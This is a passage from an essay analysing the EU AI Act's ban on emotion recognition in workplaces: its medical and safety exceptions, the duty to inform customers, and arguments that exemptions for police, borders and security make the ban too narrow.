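The Commission interprets the medical exception just as narrowly. Therapeutic uses require an approved medical device, and the exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring or software that detects burnout or depression at work. It does cover software that assists autistic employees, for instance by helping them understand their colleagues' emotions. Such software benefits the employee but intrudes on the colleagues whose faces it reads, and if it was trained on observers' guesses, it may repeat their mistakes.

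### Customers and the duty to inform

Legislators had less reason to protect customers, who can usually shop elsewhere. But an accurate reading can also harm customers. A man who frowns at a carpet to bring down its price would get a worse deal if the seller's software detected his delight. The ban does not cover this use, although the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation might apply in some cases.

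The carpet buyer's main protection at present is the duty to inform him that software is reading his emotions. The European Commission justifies this duty by the growing number of people who encounter emotion recognition without knowing it. A law firm's article on Mondaq suggests that a video game that tracks players' emotions could show a prominent pop-up before play begins. According to the Commission, the notice need not explain what the system is for, so the buyer may not learn that the seller will use his emotions to set the price.

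A notice that a camera is being used to assess people's moods also gives them a reason to manage their faces, so the software will yield less information about them. This protects people who want to hide their feelings, but it undermines any system that depends on spontaneous reactions.

High-risk status should eventually add further protection. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would give this status to smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate. The resulting duties should expose some poor systems, but they cannot make heart rate a more reliable indicator of feelings.

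### Narrower, unchanged or wider

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not ban emotion recognition at work (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). Supporters of a rule narrower than the final ban could cite Witkower, Rule and Tracy, who think that emotions reliably accompany their predicted expressions. They could also point to useful tools that the ban covers, such as software meant to prevent conflict in video meetings. A narrower law might forbid employers to base hiring, pay or promotion on emotion readings but let employees use tools whose results only they see.

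The Commission's guidelines already partly do this. They allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train staff if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job. This is sensible, but the Act itself makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a company that relied on the training example would be taking a legal risk.

*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the ban a welcome addition to the Act. The best defence of the ban's present scope is that it covers places where people cannot freely refuse, while the high-risk rules elsewhere leave room for uses that may prove beneficial. The European Commission mentions health treatment and diagnosis among the benefits. Under this defence, the science is weak in every setting, and the ban's scope depends on imbalances of power.

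The line is hard to defend on that basis, because border guards and police also have power over people who can't walk away from them. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* raised a similar concern in its title while the Act was awaiting adoption.

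The Commission's examples support this concern. The ban does not stop a bank from using cameras to detect a customer who is about to commit a robbery, if the bank has safeguards and does not track its staff. Nor does it stop security systems from looking for angry faces in a crowd. The European Commission's *Article 50* also exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes from the duty to inform. So a person whom the police are watching may have less protection than a shopper, although he could lose his freedom because of a mistake.

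On the recital's own reasoning, the case for banning emotion recognition is at least as strong at a border as in an office. Supporters of the ban's present scope can answer that preventing violence matters more than measuring a cashier's mood. That would justify a system that worked, but the American airport programme, whose officers also looked for signs of fear and deception, gives little reason to expect that such a system would work.
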